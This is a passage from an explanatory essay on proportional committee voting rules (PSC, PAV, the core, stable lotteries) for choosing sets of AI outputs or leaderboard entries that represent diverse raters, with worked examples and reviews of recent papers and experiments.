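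For rankings without ties, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues show how to make any PSC rule committee monotone by using it to remove outputs one at a time. The developer starts with all the outputs, uses the rule to choose a committee that is one smaller, deletes the output left out, and repeats with the rest. Getting from 20 outputs to 3 takes 17 rounds.

They also propose a more direct method, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which adapts the D'Hondt formula that many countries use to divide seats among parties. It treats every set of outputs as a party whose voters are the raters who rank every output in the set above every output outside it. A party's claim to the next seat is its number of voters divided by one more than the number of seats it already holds.

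In the 55-30-15 example, Group A has the strongest claim at 55, so a1 comes first. Group A's claim to another seat is then 55/2 = 27.5, while Groups B and C have a joint claim of 45 for {b1, b2, c1}. Group B has the stronger claim within that set, with 30 raters, so b1 comes second. The joint claim of B and C falls to 22.5, so a2 comes third. A fourth seat would go to b2 or c1, which are tied. The rule never drops a member as the committee grows, because it adds outputs one at a time without regard to the final number of seats. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues prove that it also satisfies PSC at every size, using the fact that each seat goes to the most underrepresented group.

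### One seat each, or seats by size?

In the example, the committee {a1, b1, c1} gives every rater their first choice. It fails PSC at the Droop quota because Group A is entitled to two seats and has only one. The committee that passes, {a1, a2, b1}, leaves out Group C's favourite.

Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that when diversity is the goal, larger groups should not get more seats. They mention AI alignment as one application and give several reasons for preferring diversity, including that people trust a process more when they can see their input counted and that a summary of a large debate is more useful if it covers more views. The usual measure of diversity is the Chamberlin–Courant score, the share of raters who have at least one committee member they accept. As Aziz and Lee note, rules built on this idea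 fail even the weaker version of PSC, because they assume a second liked output is worth nothing to a rater who already has a better one.

That assumption is often right for a menu. If each user picks one reply, including a2 doesn't help Group A, since all 55 of its raters would pick a1 anyway, but including c1 gives Group C its first choice. So {a1, b1, c1} is the better menu if the rankings are exactly as in the table.

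But 55 real raters would rarely agree so completely. If 20 of them preferred a2 to a1, a2 would give 20 people their first choice, compared with 15 for c1. A large group is likely to contain more disagreement than a small one, which is a reason to give the large group more seats even on a menu.

If the company instead assigns the three outputs at random, a Group A user gets a secular reply a third of the time under {a1, b1, c1} and two thirds of the time under {a1, a2, b1}. Giving the majority the smaller share is hard to justify in this case.

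A developer can also combine the two aims by requiring PSC at the Hare quota and then choosing the committee that covers the most raters. In the example, this selects {a1, b1, c1} if a rater is covered only when their first choice is on the committee. If a second choice also counts, a1 and b1 already cover everyone, and the third seat can go to a2. The result therefore depends on which outputs raters would accept, and rankings don't contain that information.

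### Approval ballots

On an *approval ballot*, each rater marks every output they find acceptable. This allows conditions that count how many acceptable outputs a rater gets. Three of them, from weakest to strongest, are:

- *Justified representation* (JR): if at least n/k raters all approve the same output, at least one of those raters must approve some committee member.
- *Extended justified representation* (EJR): if at least ℓn/k raters all approve the same ℓ outputs, at least one of them must approve ℓ committee members.
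- The *core*: no group S can propose a set T, with at most one output for every n/k raters in the group, such that everyone in S approves more outputs in T than on the committee.

The core implies EJR, because if a committee violated EJR for some group, that group could propose the ℓ outputs that all its members approve. The core also covers groups whose members have no approved output in common.

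JR is weaker than it sounds, since it requires only that at least one rater in each group it covers approve of a committee member. A stronger rule would require this for every rater in those groups, but Chingoma and colleagues explain that this is sometimes impossible.

The best-known rule for approval ballots is *Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. A rater who approves u committee members contributes

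$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{u}$$

to the committee's score, and PAV selects the committee with the highest total. A second approved member adds half as much as the first, so at some point another group's first member is worth more.

If each rater in the 55-30-15 example approves their top three outputs, Group A approves the three a's and the other 45 raters approve b1, b2 and c1. Under PAV, a committee of three a's scores 100.8, two a's and one other output score 127.5, and one a and two others score 122.5. PAV therefore gives Group A two seats, as STV did. But it treats a1 and a3 as equal, and likewise b1 and c1, because the ballots don't record which approved output a rater likes best.

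PAV satisfies EJR but can miss the core. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, give an example with four raters and eight seats, so each rater is worth two seats:

| Rater | Approved outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | c1, c2, c3 |
| 2 | c1, c2, c4 |
| 3 | c5 to c10 |
| 4 | c5 to c10 |

One of the committees with the highest PAV score consists of c1, c2 and c5 to c10. It gives raters 1 and 2 two approved members each. Together they are entitled to four seats, and filling those with c1, c2, c3 and c4 would give them three approved members each. They get too little because PAV counts c1 and c2 in full for both raters, even though these two outputs fill only half of their four seats. The problem is rare on short menus, since with up to eight seats at least one of the committees with the highest PAV score is always in the core.

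### Why the core is never empty

Becker and colleagues proved that every approval election has a committee in the core, which had been an open question for years. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof during a long session with the researchers, who were at first looking for an approximation. The proof checker Lean has verified the result for the Hare quota.

The proof gives each rater a budget of 1, which the rater divides between payments to approved committee members and an unspent *reserve*. A committee is in the core if there are payments that meet four conditions, where q is the quota:

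1. Each rater's payments and reserve add up to 1.
2. No payment by a rater is larger than that rater's reserve.
3. For each output outside the committee, the raters who approve it hold less than q in reserve between them.
4. No committee member receives more than q in total.

Suppose such payments exist, but a group S wants to replace the committee with a set T. For each output in T that they approve, let raters in S pay the old amount if it was already on the committee and their full reserve if it is new. Every rater in S approves more outputs in T than on the committee, so each gains more approved outputs than they lose. By condition 2, a reserve covers each lost payment, and at least one more reserve is left over. Each rater therefore pays at least 1, and the group pays at least |S|. But by conditions 3 and 4, each output in T receives at most q, and the new ones receive less, so the total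 is below q|T|. Hence |S| < q|T|, which means the group is too small to claim |T| seats.

The committee {a1, a2, b1} passes this test with the approvals above. Each Group A rater can pay a third to a1, pay a third to a2 and keep a third. The other 45 raters can each pay half to b1 and keep half. No member receives more than 22.5, and for each of a3, b2 and c1, the supporters keep at most 22.5 in total, which is below either quota.

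Group A's raters approve only one member of {a1, b1, c1}, so condition 2 requires each of them to keep at least half. Together they keep at least 27.5 for a2, which is below the Hare quota of 33.3 but above the Droop quota of 25. The committee is in the core for Hare but not for Droop, as with PSC.

The remaining step is to show that some committee always has suitable payments. If each rater splits their budget equally among the reserve and the committee members they approve, the committees that PAV selects meet the first three conditions. They can fail the fourth in the example with four raters, because raters 1 and 2 each pay a third to c1, so c1 receives two thirds, more than the quota of one half.

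Becker and colleagues therefore allow a rater to split the budget unequally, but they define a score, *harmonic entropy*, that favors even splits. An equal split gets the same score as in PAV, and an uneven split with the same number of parts gets a lower one. If the committee gains an output that the rater approves, the rater can reduce the largest parts of the budget to a common level and use the amount freed to give the new output an equal part. This raises the rater's score by exactly the size of the old reserve.

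The *harmonic entropy rule* selects the committee and payments with the highest total score, subject to conditions 1, 2 and 4. Condition 3 then follows:

- Suppose it failed, so that the supporters of some outside output held at least q in reserve. Adding that output would raise the best possible total by at least q.
- The committee would then have k + 1 members. The proof shows that we can always remove one of them and lower the total by at most n/(k+1).
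- Since q is larger than n/(k+1), the swap would increase the total, which is impossible because the total was already as high as it could be.

Finding the best committee is NP-hard, but the argument works for any committee that no single swap improves by much. A computer can find such a committee in polynomial time by starting with any committee and swapping members. A committee in the core also provably exists for the Droop quota.

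### What approvals add to comparisons

Ranked ballots have no such guarantee. In the earlier election with 20 raters and five seats, no committee was locally stable, partly because two groups of six raters with cyclic preferences needed two seats each. If the six raters in such a group instead approve all three outputs in their cycle, one seat is enough to satisfy any claim they have under the core. They may still slightly prefer another output, but that preference no longer gives them grounds to object.

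The core therefore always exists partly because approval ballots leave out some complaints. Whether this is reasonable depends on which outputs raters find acceptable, and pairwise comparisons don't show that. Group C's ranking begins c1 ≻ b1 ≻ b2. If its 15 raters would accept b1, the committee {a1, a2, b1} gives everyone something acceptable. If they would accept only c1, the committee contains nothing they accept, even though their comparisons would be the same. A reward model doesn't show what is acceptable either, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so no particular score means "acceptable".

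One way around this is to treat each rater's top r outputs as approved and require JR for every r at once. This condition, *Rank-JR*, is always possible to satisfy, but Aziz, Lederer and colleagues prove that it conflicts with committee monotonicity. Suppose four groups of 25 raters have different favourites but all rank d second. With two seats, the committee must include d, because otherwise at least 50 raters, enough for a seat, would have neither of their top two outputs. With four seats, each group is large enough to claim its own favourite, so the committee must drop d, which committee monotonicity forbids.

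It is also difficult to find one rule that works well on both ranked and approval ballots. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) finds that the Solid Coalition Refinement rule gives weaker guarantees on approval ballots than the best rules designed for them. A modified version satisfies a stronger form of EJR on approval ballots, but it can violate PSC when rankings contain ties.

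The simplest remedy is to ask raters, after they rank four answers, to mark the lowest-ranked one they would still be content to receive. This takes a few seconds and adds an approval ballot to the ranking. The marks would need some care, because a lenient rater who accepts all four answers, or a strict one who accepts none, would have no influence on which of the four the committee includes.

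## Can pooled pairwise comparisons show that a group has been left out?

STV, the Expanding Approvals Rule and PAV all require each rater's own ballot, but developers often have only pooled pairwise shares. Pooling removes the record of which answers came from the same person, and without it a developer often can't tell whether a committee has left a group out.

### Two electorates with the same shares

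Suppose 100 raters judge three outputs, a, b and c, and the developer has two seats to fill. Here are two possible preference profiles.

| Profile | Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| P | 40 | c ≻ b ≻ a |
| Q | 20 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| Q | 40 | a ≻ c ≻ b |
| Q | 40 | b ≻ c ≻ a |

In P, the same 60 raters form all three majorities. In Q, the 40 raters who put b first are in the majority for b over c and in the minority on the other two pairs. Yet in both profiles, 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c.

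The next table counts the raters who prefer the outsider to both committee members.

| Committee | Outsider | Objectors in P | Objectors in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | c | 40 | 0 |
| {a, c} | b | 0 | 40 |
| {b, c} | a | 60 | 60 |

The Droop quota for two seats is 34, so only {a, c} is locally stable in P and only {a, b} in Q. A deterministic rule that uses only pairwise shares has the same input in both profiles, so it selects the same committee and fails in at least one of them, even though each has a locally stable committee. A rule that chooses at random will pick the stable committee at most half the time in at least one of the two profiles. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimates of the three 60% shares more precise.

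The example works for quotas from 34 to 40. At the Hare quota of 50, a group of 40 is too small to object, so {a, b} and {a, c} are both locally stable in both profiles. We can get a pair of profiles that works at that quota from a construction by Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024). In the first profile, 50 raters rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 50 rank c ≻ b ≻ a, so only {a, c} is locally stable. In the second, 50 rank b ≻ a ≻ c and 50 rank c ≻ a ≻ b, so only {b, c} is locally stable. Every pair of outputs ties in both profiles.

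Gehrlein stability depends only on the pairwise shares, so it selects {a, b} in both P and Q, where a and b each beat c by 60 to 40. This committee gives every rater their first choice in Q, but in P it gives 40 raters their two least favourite outputs. A developer can find the Gehrlein-stable committee from pooled data but can't tell from the same data which outcome it produces.

Bradley–Terry scores have the same limitation. If the developer fits them to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a scores about 0.27 above b, and b about 0.27 above c, in both profiles, so the top two are a and b either way. The fit is slightly off, since it predicts that 57% of raters prefer a to b and 63% prefer a to c, but the error is the same in P and Q, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. The shares also fit a third possibility with no group to leave out, in which all 100 raters are alike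 and each has a 60% chance of choosing the alphabetically earlier output in any pair.

### What the shares can still prove

Pooled shares can sometimes prove that a committee is locally stable. Anyone who prefers an outsider to the whole committee also prefers it to each member, so the number of these objectors can't exceed the outsider's smallest share against any member. In the 55-30-15 example, take the committee {a1, a2, b1}. Only 15 raters prefer c1 to b1, nobody prefers b2 to b1, and 30 prefer a3 to a1, so at most 30 raters prefer any one outsider to the whole committee. This proves local stability for the Hare quota of 34, but it isn't enough to prove it for the Droop quota of 26.

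Proving that a committee has left people out is harder, but it is possible, for example, when nearly all raters agree on how the members compare with each other. Suppose a committee consists of outputs a and b. If 40% of raters prefer another output, c, to a, and 95% prefer a to b, then at least 35% hold both preferences and so prefer c to both members. This might happen when the members are near-copies and one is plainly better than the other.

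The method already fails for the committee {a1, a2, a3}. For each member, exactly 45 raters prefer b1 to that member. But 30 raters prefer a2 to a1 and 30 prefer a3 to a1, so under these bounds, everyone who prefers b1 to one member could still prefer another member to b1. The bounds therefore allow any number of objectors from 0 to 45, although the true number is 45.

### The six-model leaderboard

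Haghtalab and colleagues published a similar example with six models. In the electorate from the first section, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. Their second electorate has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. Half of the people rank *a* first, 30% rank *b* first and 20% rank *c* first, while everyone ranks *f* fourth. In both electorates, for any two models, 60% of people prefer the one earlier in the alphabet.

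The Bradley–Terry leaderboard therefore has the same top three, *a*, *b* and *c*, for both electorates, although they leave the 40% unrepresented in the first and include everyone's favourite in the second.

This shows that the usual leaderboard can go wrong, but another rule could still avoid the error. The committee {*a*, *b*, *f*} is locally stable in both electorates. Nobody objects to it in the first, and in the second the largest group of objectors is the 20% who prefer *c*. A cautious rule could therefore always select that committee when given these shares. P and Q are a stronger counterexample, because no committee of two is locally stable in both at the Droop quota.

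### Asking about more outputs at once

A developer could ask raters to rank three or four outputs at a time, and Halpern and colleagues studied how much this helps. They call two profiles *t-indistinguishable* if every question about at most t candidates gets the same distribution of answers in both. Two profiles are therefore 2-indistinguishable when their pairwise shares match.

Asking raters about more than two candidates at a time helps less than one might expect. Halpern and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the candidate with the most first choices unless it asks about all m candidates at once. Without such questions, even a randomised method has only a 1/m chance of success in the worst case, the same as picking a candidate at random. The same is true of finding the STV winner for a single seat. Pairwise comparisons are enough, however, to find the Borda winner.

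Their proof builds rankings around two candidates, a and b. For each rater, a coin toss for each other candidate decides whether it goes in an upper or a lower part of the ranking. Both parts are shuffled, and a and b go next to each other between them. Candidate a comes before b if the upper part contains an even number of candidates, and after b if it contains an odd number. Since zero is even, a tops every ballot whose upper part is empty, and b never tops a ballot. Swapping a and b on every ballot gives a second profile, where b tops some ballots and a never does.

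Any question that omits a candidate gets the same answers in both profiles. If it omits a or b, the order of those two can't affect the answer, because they are always neighbours. If it omits another candidate, that candidate is equally likely to be in either part. The number of candidates in the upper part is then equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the raters say about the rest, so a comes before b as often as after it. With three candidates, this construction produces the two tied profiles that we used for the Hare quota.

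### Why such questions can't verify PSC

By mixing many relabelled copies of these profiles, Halpern and colleagues get one profile for each candidate. That candidate has the most first choices in its own profile, yet all the profiles give the same answers to any question that omits a candidate. For three candidates, x's profile with 100 raters looks like this:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | x ≻ y ≻ z |
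| 25 | x ≻ z ≻ y |
| 25 | y ≻ z ≻ x |
| 25 | z ≻ y ≻ x |

Suppose raters rank three outputs, half of them put x first, the other half put it last, and every pair ties. Every pair would also tie if all six possible rankings were equally common. A developer who sees only the pairwise results therefore can't tell whether the raters are sharply divided or ranking at random.

Haghtalab and colleagues use these profiles to prove that comparisons of k candidates at a time can't verify PSC for a committee of size k. Take k = 2 and the committee {y, z}. In x's profile, 50 raters put x first, which is more than a third of the electorate, so PSC at the Droop quota requires x and the committee fails. In y's and z's profiles, the candidate those 50 raters put first is on the committee and no other group has an unmet claim, so the committee satisfies PSC. A method that uses only pairwise comparisons gets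 identical data in all three cases, so it gives the same answer each time and is wrong in at least one.

For a larger committee, the proof uses k + 1 candidates and one profile for each. In each candidate's profile, more than a fraction 1/(k+1) of the raters rank that candidate first. Every ballot ranks any further candidates last, in the same order. A committee of k of the k + 1 candidates violates PSC in the missing candidate's profile and satisfies it in the others, but questions about k candidates get the same answers in every profile.

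The paper adds that no randomised method can be right with probability above k/(k+1). For checking a given committee, its argument gives a stricter limit of one half, because a method must return the verdict "satisfies PSC" with the same probability in every profile, and that verdict is false in one of them. The k/(k+1) limit does apply to finding a committee, since any committee of k must miss at least one of the k + 1 candidates.

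The result doesn't matter if raters have already ranked the whole list. In OpenAI's project, each person ranked all four candidate answers to a prompt, so the organisers could check PSC directly. Splitting those rankings into pairs and pooling them would discard the information needed for the check.

### Linking a few answers to the same rater

The same profiles also show that no exact test of local stability at the Droop quota can rely only on questions about k candidates at a time. In x's profile, 50 raters prefer x to both members of {y, z}, but only 25 do in y's profile.

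To check local stability, however, the developer only needs to show raters the committee together with one outsider and ask which they like best. The share who choose the outsider is the share who object. For the committee {a, b} and the outsider c, 40% of raters choose c in P and nobody does in Q, so the answers distinguish P from Q.

Pairwise comparisons can show whether a rater prefers an outside output to every member of the committee, as long as the developer records which comparisons came from the same person. For a committee of k outputs, it takes k − 1 comparisons to find the rater's favourite member and one more to compare that favourite with the outside output. The developer can link these k answers without knowing who the rater is.

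That checks one committee against one outsider. Finding a good committee takes more work because there are many possible committees. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt *iterated rounding*, the method behind the earlier bound of 16/k. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019) designed it in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* for a setting where the rule is given complete rankings.

### The stable lottery

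Iterated rounding starts from a *stable lottery*, an idea from *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019). A stable lottery picks a committee of size k at random so that, for every candidate, the expected share of raters who prefer that candidate to the chosen committee is below 1/k. The share may be higher for individual committees, as long as the average is below 1/k.

For ranked ballots, a stable lottery always exists, even when no locally stable committee does. The earlier election had 20 raters and five seats but needed six: one each for v and w, and two for each of the two cycles of three outputs. Suppose we fill those six seats, choosing at random which two outputs represent each cycle, and then remove one of the six at random. Some group is always a seat short, but which group depends on the draw. On average, 10/9 raters then prefer the strongest challenger to every member of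 the committee, well below the quota of 4.

A website could use a lottery directly by showing different menus to different visitors. Iterated rounding instead turns lotteries into one fixed committee.

### Iterated rounding, step by step

We measure how well a committee S suits a particular rater by its *rank*, the chance that the rater likes S at least as much as a committee drawn from the lottery, judging each by its best member. We can call a rater satisfied if the rank is at least 1/4.

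1. **Find a stable lottery** over committees of size k/2, using half of the seats.
2. **Pick one committee from it** that leaves as few raters unsatisfied as possible. For any rater, a random draw falls in the worst quarter of the lottery at most a quarter of the time. An average draw therefore leaves at most a quarter of the raters unsatisfied, so some committee does at least that well.
3. **Set the satisfied raters aside** and repeat with the others, using half as many seats as in the round before. The final committee combines the choices from all the rounds.

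We still have to show that few satisfied raters object. Suppose a satisfied rater prefers an outsider z to S. That rater likes S at least as much as a quarter of the draws, so they prefer z to at least a quarter of the draws. If 8/k of all raters were such raters, the average share preferring z to a random draw would be at least (1/4)(8/k) = 2/k. But the lottery is stable and draws committees of size k/2, so that average is below 2/k. The first round therefore contributes less than 8/k to the objecting share.

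In the second round, the lottery has half as many seats, which doubles the limit, but the limit now applies to at most a quarter of the raters, so the bound is half that of the first round. The bound halves again in every later round for the same reason, and the bounds add up to 16/k.

Halving the seats each time is the best choice for this argument. If each round has α times the seats of the one before, and we set the threshold for satisfaction at its best value, α/2, the total is

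$$\frac{4}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} \cdot \frac{1}{k}$$

which is smallest when α = 1/2. Jiang and colleagues also prove a factor of 32 for much more general preferences, where raters may judge whole committees in any way provided that an extra member never makes a committee worse.

### Running it on comparisons

A platform that collects comparisons doesn't know anyone's full ranking, so Haghtalab and colleagues estimate the ranks. They draw several committees from the lottery and, for each one, ask the rater enough questions to compare the rater's favourite member of S with their favourite member of the drawn committee. The estimate is the fraction of these comparisons that S wins or ties.

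To find the raters who belong in a later round, the algorithm samples new raters and collects their comparisons for the committees from all earlier rounds. It keeps those whose estimated ranks are all low. Each committee is half the size of the one before, so the total number of comparisons across rounds is only a constant multiple of the number in the first. The number of comparisons per rater therefore grows roughly in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors. The total number of raters grows polynomially with the number of candidates.

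With an estimation error of ε, the factor of 16 becomes 16 + O(ε). The paper gives 18.97 for ε = 0.01 and 39.2 for ε = 0.05. The guarantee is this factor divided by the committee size k, so it rules out nothing for a menu of three replies, or for any committee with fewer than 19 seats at ε = 0.01 or 40 seats at ε = 0.05.

The phrase "about k comparisons" also leaves out a large constant, because the number of lottery draws grows with 1/ε². By the paper's formula, estimating a single rank with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 draws for an error of 0.01 and about 1,200 for an error of 0.05, and each draw requires several comparisons. No volunteer would answer that many questions. In practice, far fewer can be enough, and a simulated run for five seats used a median of 38 comparisons per person. I would therefore treat the theorem as showing that linked answers are enough in principle, and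 use experiments to judge the algorithm at realistic sizes.

A leaderboard's top k should be approximately stable for every k. Haghtalab and colleagues build such a leaderboard by selecting committees of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and listing their members in that order without repeats. The top k then includes a whole committee of at least k/4 members. Anyone who prefers an outsider to the entire top k also prefers it to that committee, so the approximation factor at most quadruples, from about 16 to about 64.

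The method also assumes that each person answers according to a fixed ranking and that the platform can choose each pair based on earlier answers. A developer can't run it on past Arena votes, because users chose how many votes to cast and the site chose the pairs for other reasons.

### Searching with fewer questions

In *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*, Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026) work out how many comparisons it takes to find a good θ-winning committee, the kind Elkind and colleagues introduced. The highest θ that a committee achieves is one minus its objecting share, so the aim is again to keep the largest group of objectors small. The paper is about choosing a team of AI systems. Its voters are tasks, and each task's ranking orders the systems by how well they handled it. The same mathematics applies when the voters are raters.

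Checking a single committee takes fairly few comparisons. The number grows roughly in proportion to m/ε², where m is the number of candidates and ε is the acceptable error. For 20 outputs, 3 seats and an error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, about 1,300 raters are enough by a standard sampling bound. Each rater makes 2 comparisons to find their favourite committee member and 17 more to test it against the outputs outside the committee, for a total of about 25,000 comparisons. If raters will make only three comparisons each, the developer needs a separate sample for each of those 17 outputs, or about 22,000 raters in all.

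Searching every committee takes more comparisons. By the paper's formula, finding a committee of three within 5 points of the best takes about 10,800 complete rankings of the 20 outputs, or roughly 700,000 comparisons. A cleverer method can reduce this number only so far in the worst case, since Neoh and colleagues prove that even choosing the best committee of one requires a number of comparisons proportional to m/ε².

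Building the committee greedily, by adding whichever output helps most at each step, can stall. Suppose 40 raters rank a ≻ d ≻ b, 40 rank b ≻ d ≻ a, and 20 put d first. The best single output is d, with 40 objectors. Adding a leaves 40 raters who prefer b, and adding b leaves 40 who prefer a, so neither addition alone reduces the number of objectors. With two seats, the greedy committee has 40 objectors, while {a, b} has 20.

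Neoh and colleagues replace the worst outsider with a weighted average over possible rivals. A committee's score is how often a random rater likes some member at least as much as a rival drawn using those weights. If the rival is a or b with equal probability, {d} scores 60% and {d, a} scores 80%, so the greedy method can now improve the score by adding a to {d}. For any fixed weights, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score, minus a small error.

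The method needs fewer comparisons because it tests new candidates only where the current committee fails. It draws a rater and a rival and first tests the committee against that rival. With {d}, this settles 60% of cases. In the other 40%, each possible addition needs one comparison with the rival. If a few candidates are clearly better additions than the rest, the method needs even fewer comparisons, because it can drop the weak ones early.

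Good average performance can hide a rival that many raters prefer, if that rival has little weight. The full method therefore runs many rounds, giving more weight to rivals that have done well against the committees so far, and produces a list of committees of size k. If the developer draws one at random, then for every rival, the chance that a random rater finds some committee member at least as good as the rival is at least 63% of the best achievable θ, minus a small error. Combining all the committees on the list into one large committee gives the same guarantee, but the method gives no guarantee for a single fixed committee of size k.

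Even the lottery's guarantee is weak for a minority. If some committee had no objectors, the method could still return a lottery under which 37% of raters, on average, preferred the same rival, which is more than a Hare quota for three seats (one third of raters).

A more practical use is to let several methods propose committees and then test them all on the same raters. The number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of proposals. By the same sampling bound as before, ten committees of three need about 1,800 raters instead of 1,300. Each rater would have to rank all 20 outputs, which takes more than 60 comparisons. A developer can run that many on a stored task and get consistent answers, but people may be answering carelessly by the end.

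## What happened when committee rules were tried on language models?

Most experiments with committee rules on language models rely on simulated raters. The voters include simulated users, exam questions and characters played by a language model. Thousands of real people took part in experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system for drafting group statements, but it selects one statement rather than a committee.

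### Leaderboards with simulated users

Haghtalab and colleagues tested their leaderboard methods on users drawn from *Mallows models*. A Mallows model has a central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the more they differ from it. A ranking's probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central ranking and φ, the *dispersion*, is between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.1, each reversed pair makes a ranking a tenth as likely, so most users' rankings are close to the central one. At φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely.

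The first test had 20 candidates and k equal groups, each with its own random central ranking. The committee had k seats, so each group was exactly the size of the Hare quota. The researchers compared the committee from iterated rounding with the top k candidates in a Bradley–Terry ranking and with a committee of the first choices from each central ranking. They repeated this ten times for each k and measured the *stability ratio*, which is k times the objecting share. A committee with a ratio of 1 or less counts as locally stable.

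Iterated rounding produced stable committees across the sizes tested, although the theory guarantees only a ratio of about 16. The Bradley–Terry committees failed at many sizes when φ was 0.1 or 0.5. Lack of data can't explain this, because the model was fitted to every pairwise comparison from 10,000 users.

The committee of central first choices did well at low dispersion but failed at φ = 0.9. In a Mallows model with 20 candidates, the share of users who rank the central first choice at the top is (1 − φ)/(1 − φ²⁰), which is 90% at φ = 0.1 but only 11% at φ = 0.9. Knowing a group's central ranking therefore doesn't help much if its members' rankings vary a lot.

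The method still requires many users, and many answers from some of them. One run for a five-seat committee sampled 18,540 simulated users, and the most questions any one user answered was 98, though 69 are enough to rank all 20 candidates. With so few candidates, a platform might do better to collect some complete rankings.

### A simulation built from Arena votes

The second test used central rankings drawn from real votes. Haghtalab and colleagues took a public dataset of roughly 140,000 Arena comparisons and kept the 20 models with the highest overall scores and the 20 largest categories of prompts. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each category and made it the centre of a Mallows model, weighted by the category's share of the comparisons. The users were still simulated because the new methods can't run on past votes.

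| Dispersion φ | Users who put their category's top model first | Bradley–Terry lists that broke local stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | Top 4 and top 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Top 5 |
| 0.9 | 11% | None |

Both new methods, the leaderboard built from committees of doubling size and the one that adds one model at a time, kept every list stable at all three dispersions. Adding one model at a time has no strong guarantee, but it did slightly better. In an example run, it required a median of 5 comparisons per user, against 24 for the other method, but it needed 74,150 users instead of 39,080.

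We can work out from the published weights why the Bradley–Terry lists failed. Two categories, which together contain 30% of users, rank a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but the Bradley–Terry ranking places it sixth. At φ = 0.1, about 90% of these users, or 27% of all users, prefer the preview to every other model. The top 4 fails because 27% is more than a quarter, and the top 5 fails because it is more than a fifth. The top 3 passes because 27% is less than a third, and the top 6 includes the preview.

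The harm here looks small, because the users left out mostly wanted an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in first place on the Bradley–Terry list. Local stability treats two versions of one model as separate candidates, just like models from rival companies. At φ = 0.1, an example run of the one-at-a-time method gave these two versions the top two places.

The groups are also categories of prompts, not of people, so someone who asks for both code and a poem belongs to two of them. The experiment shows that an ordinary leaderboard can neglect a common use of chatbots, but it doesn't show that Arena's ranking harms any demographic minority. The size of the problem also depends on φ, which the researchers set by hand instead of estimating from the votes. The ordinary leaderboard passes if users within a category disagree as much as they do at φ = 0.9.

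### Exam questions as voters

Neoh and colleagues used real model outputs, but the voters in their experiments were tasks rather than people. In the first experiment, the voters were 1,976 questions in Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Thai, each paired with a text containing the answer. Each candidate was a small language model run with a particular prompt. The researchers ran five models, each specialised in one of the languages, with 20 different prompts each, then dropped 11 variants that were too slow, which left 89 candidates. A committee succeeds on a question if at least one member answers it correctly.

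The researchers chose committees using 1,482 of the questions and tested them on the other 494. The table gives the share of test questions on which each committee succeeded.

| Method | 3 seats | 7 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate individual candidates | 56.2% | 65.2% |
| Best of a random sample of committees | 58.6% | 75.6% |
| Adaptive greedy method | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| Best possible committee for the test questions | 68.8% | 85.4% |

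The paper doesn't mention Gehrlein stability, but the first row is in effect a Gehrlein-stable committee. Suppose each question votes for x over y if only x answers it correctly, and abstains if both or neither do. The lead of x over y is then the number of questions x gets right minus the number y gets right, since the questions that both get right cancel out. The more accurate candidate always wins, so there are no cycles, and the k most accurate candidates beat all the others. When one good answer is enough, this committee scored 8 percentage points lower than the greedy method's with three seats and 14 points lower with seven.

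The five most accurate candidates were all versions of the Japanese specialist, and the best of them answered only 43% of the training questions correctly. When the researchers removed all five, the success rate of the three most accurate remaining candidates was 60%, up from 56% for the original three, because the replacements covered more languages.

Two simpler greedy methods came within about one point of the adaptive one. The gain therefore came from looking for candidates that make up for each other's mistakes, and the adaptive choice of questions added little. The adaptive method also didn't save work at this budget. The results in the table used about a million lookups, many of them repeats, while the full set of training answers has only 131,898 entries. Recording every answer and running an ordinary greedy search would have taken less work here, though the adaptive method could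 save work with a much larger supply of questions.

The second experiment ranked 37 models by score, with ties, on each of 215 questions from LiveBench, a public benchmark. The researchers chose committees using 107 of the questions and tested them on the other 108. One outside model outscored all three models with the best average rank on 12 test questions. For the paper's lottery over committees, the figure was 5 on average, which equals the best possible result. For committees of seven, the figures were 5 for the models with the best average rank, about 4 for the lottery and 1 for the best possible committee.

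Even 12 out of 108 is only 11%, far below the Hare quota of a third, so all of these committees are locally stable. The rankings differed little from question to question. OpenAI's o1-preview had an average rank of 1.4 on the training questions, so it was at or near the top almost every time. Raters choosing between secular and religious replies are unlikely to agree as much.

### Choosing one statement for everyone

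When a group needs a single text, the minority has a stake in how much that text reflects its views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind to write such texts. Participants write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts 16 group statements. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks one. The system does this four times, and the participants then rank the four winning drafts themselves. They can also criticise the winner, after which the system writes new versions.

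Both votes use the Schulze rule. It compares two candidates by the strongest chain of majority wins leading from one to the other. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. If there is a Condorcet winner, Schulze elects it, so in the 55-30-15 example it picks a1, Group B's last choice.

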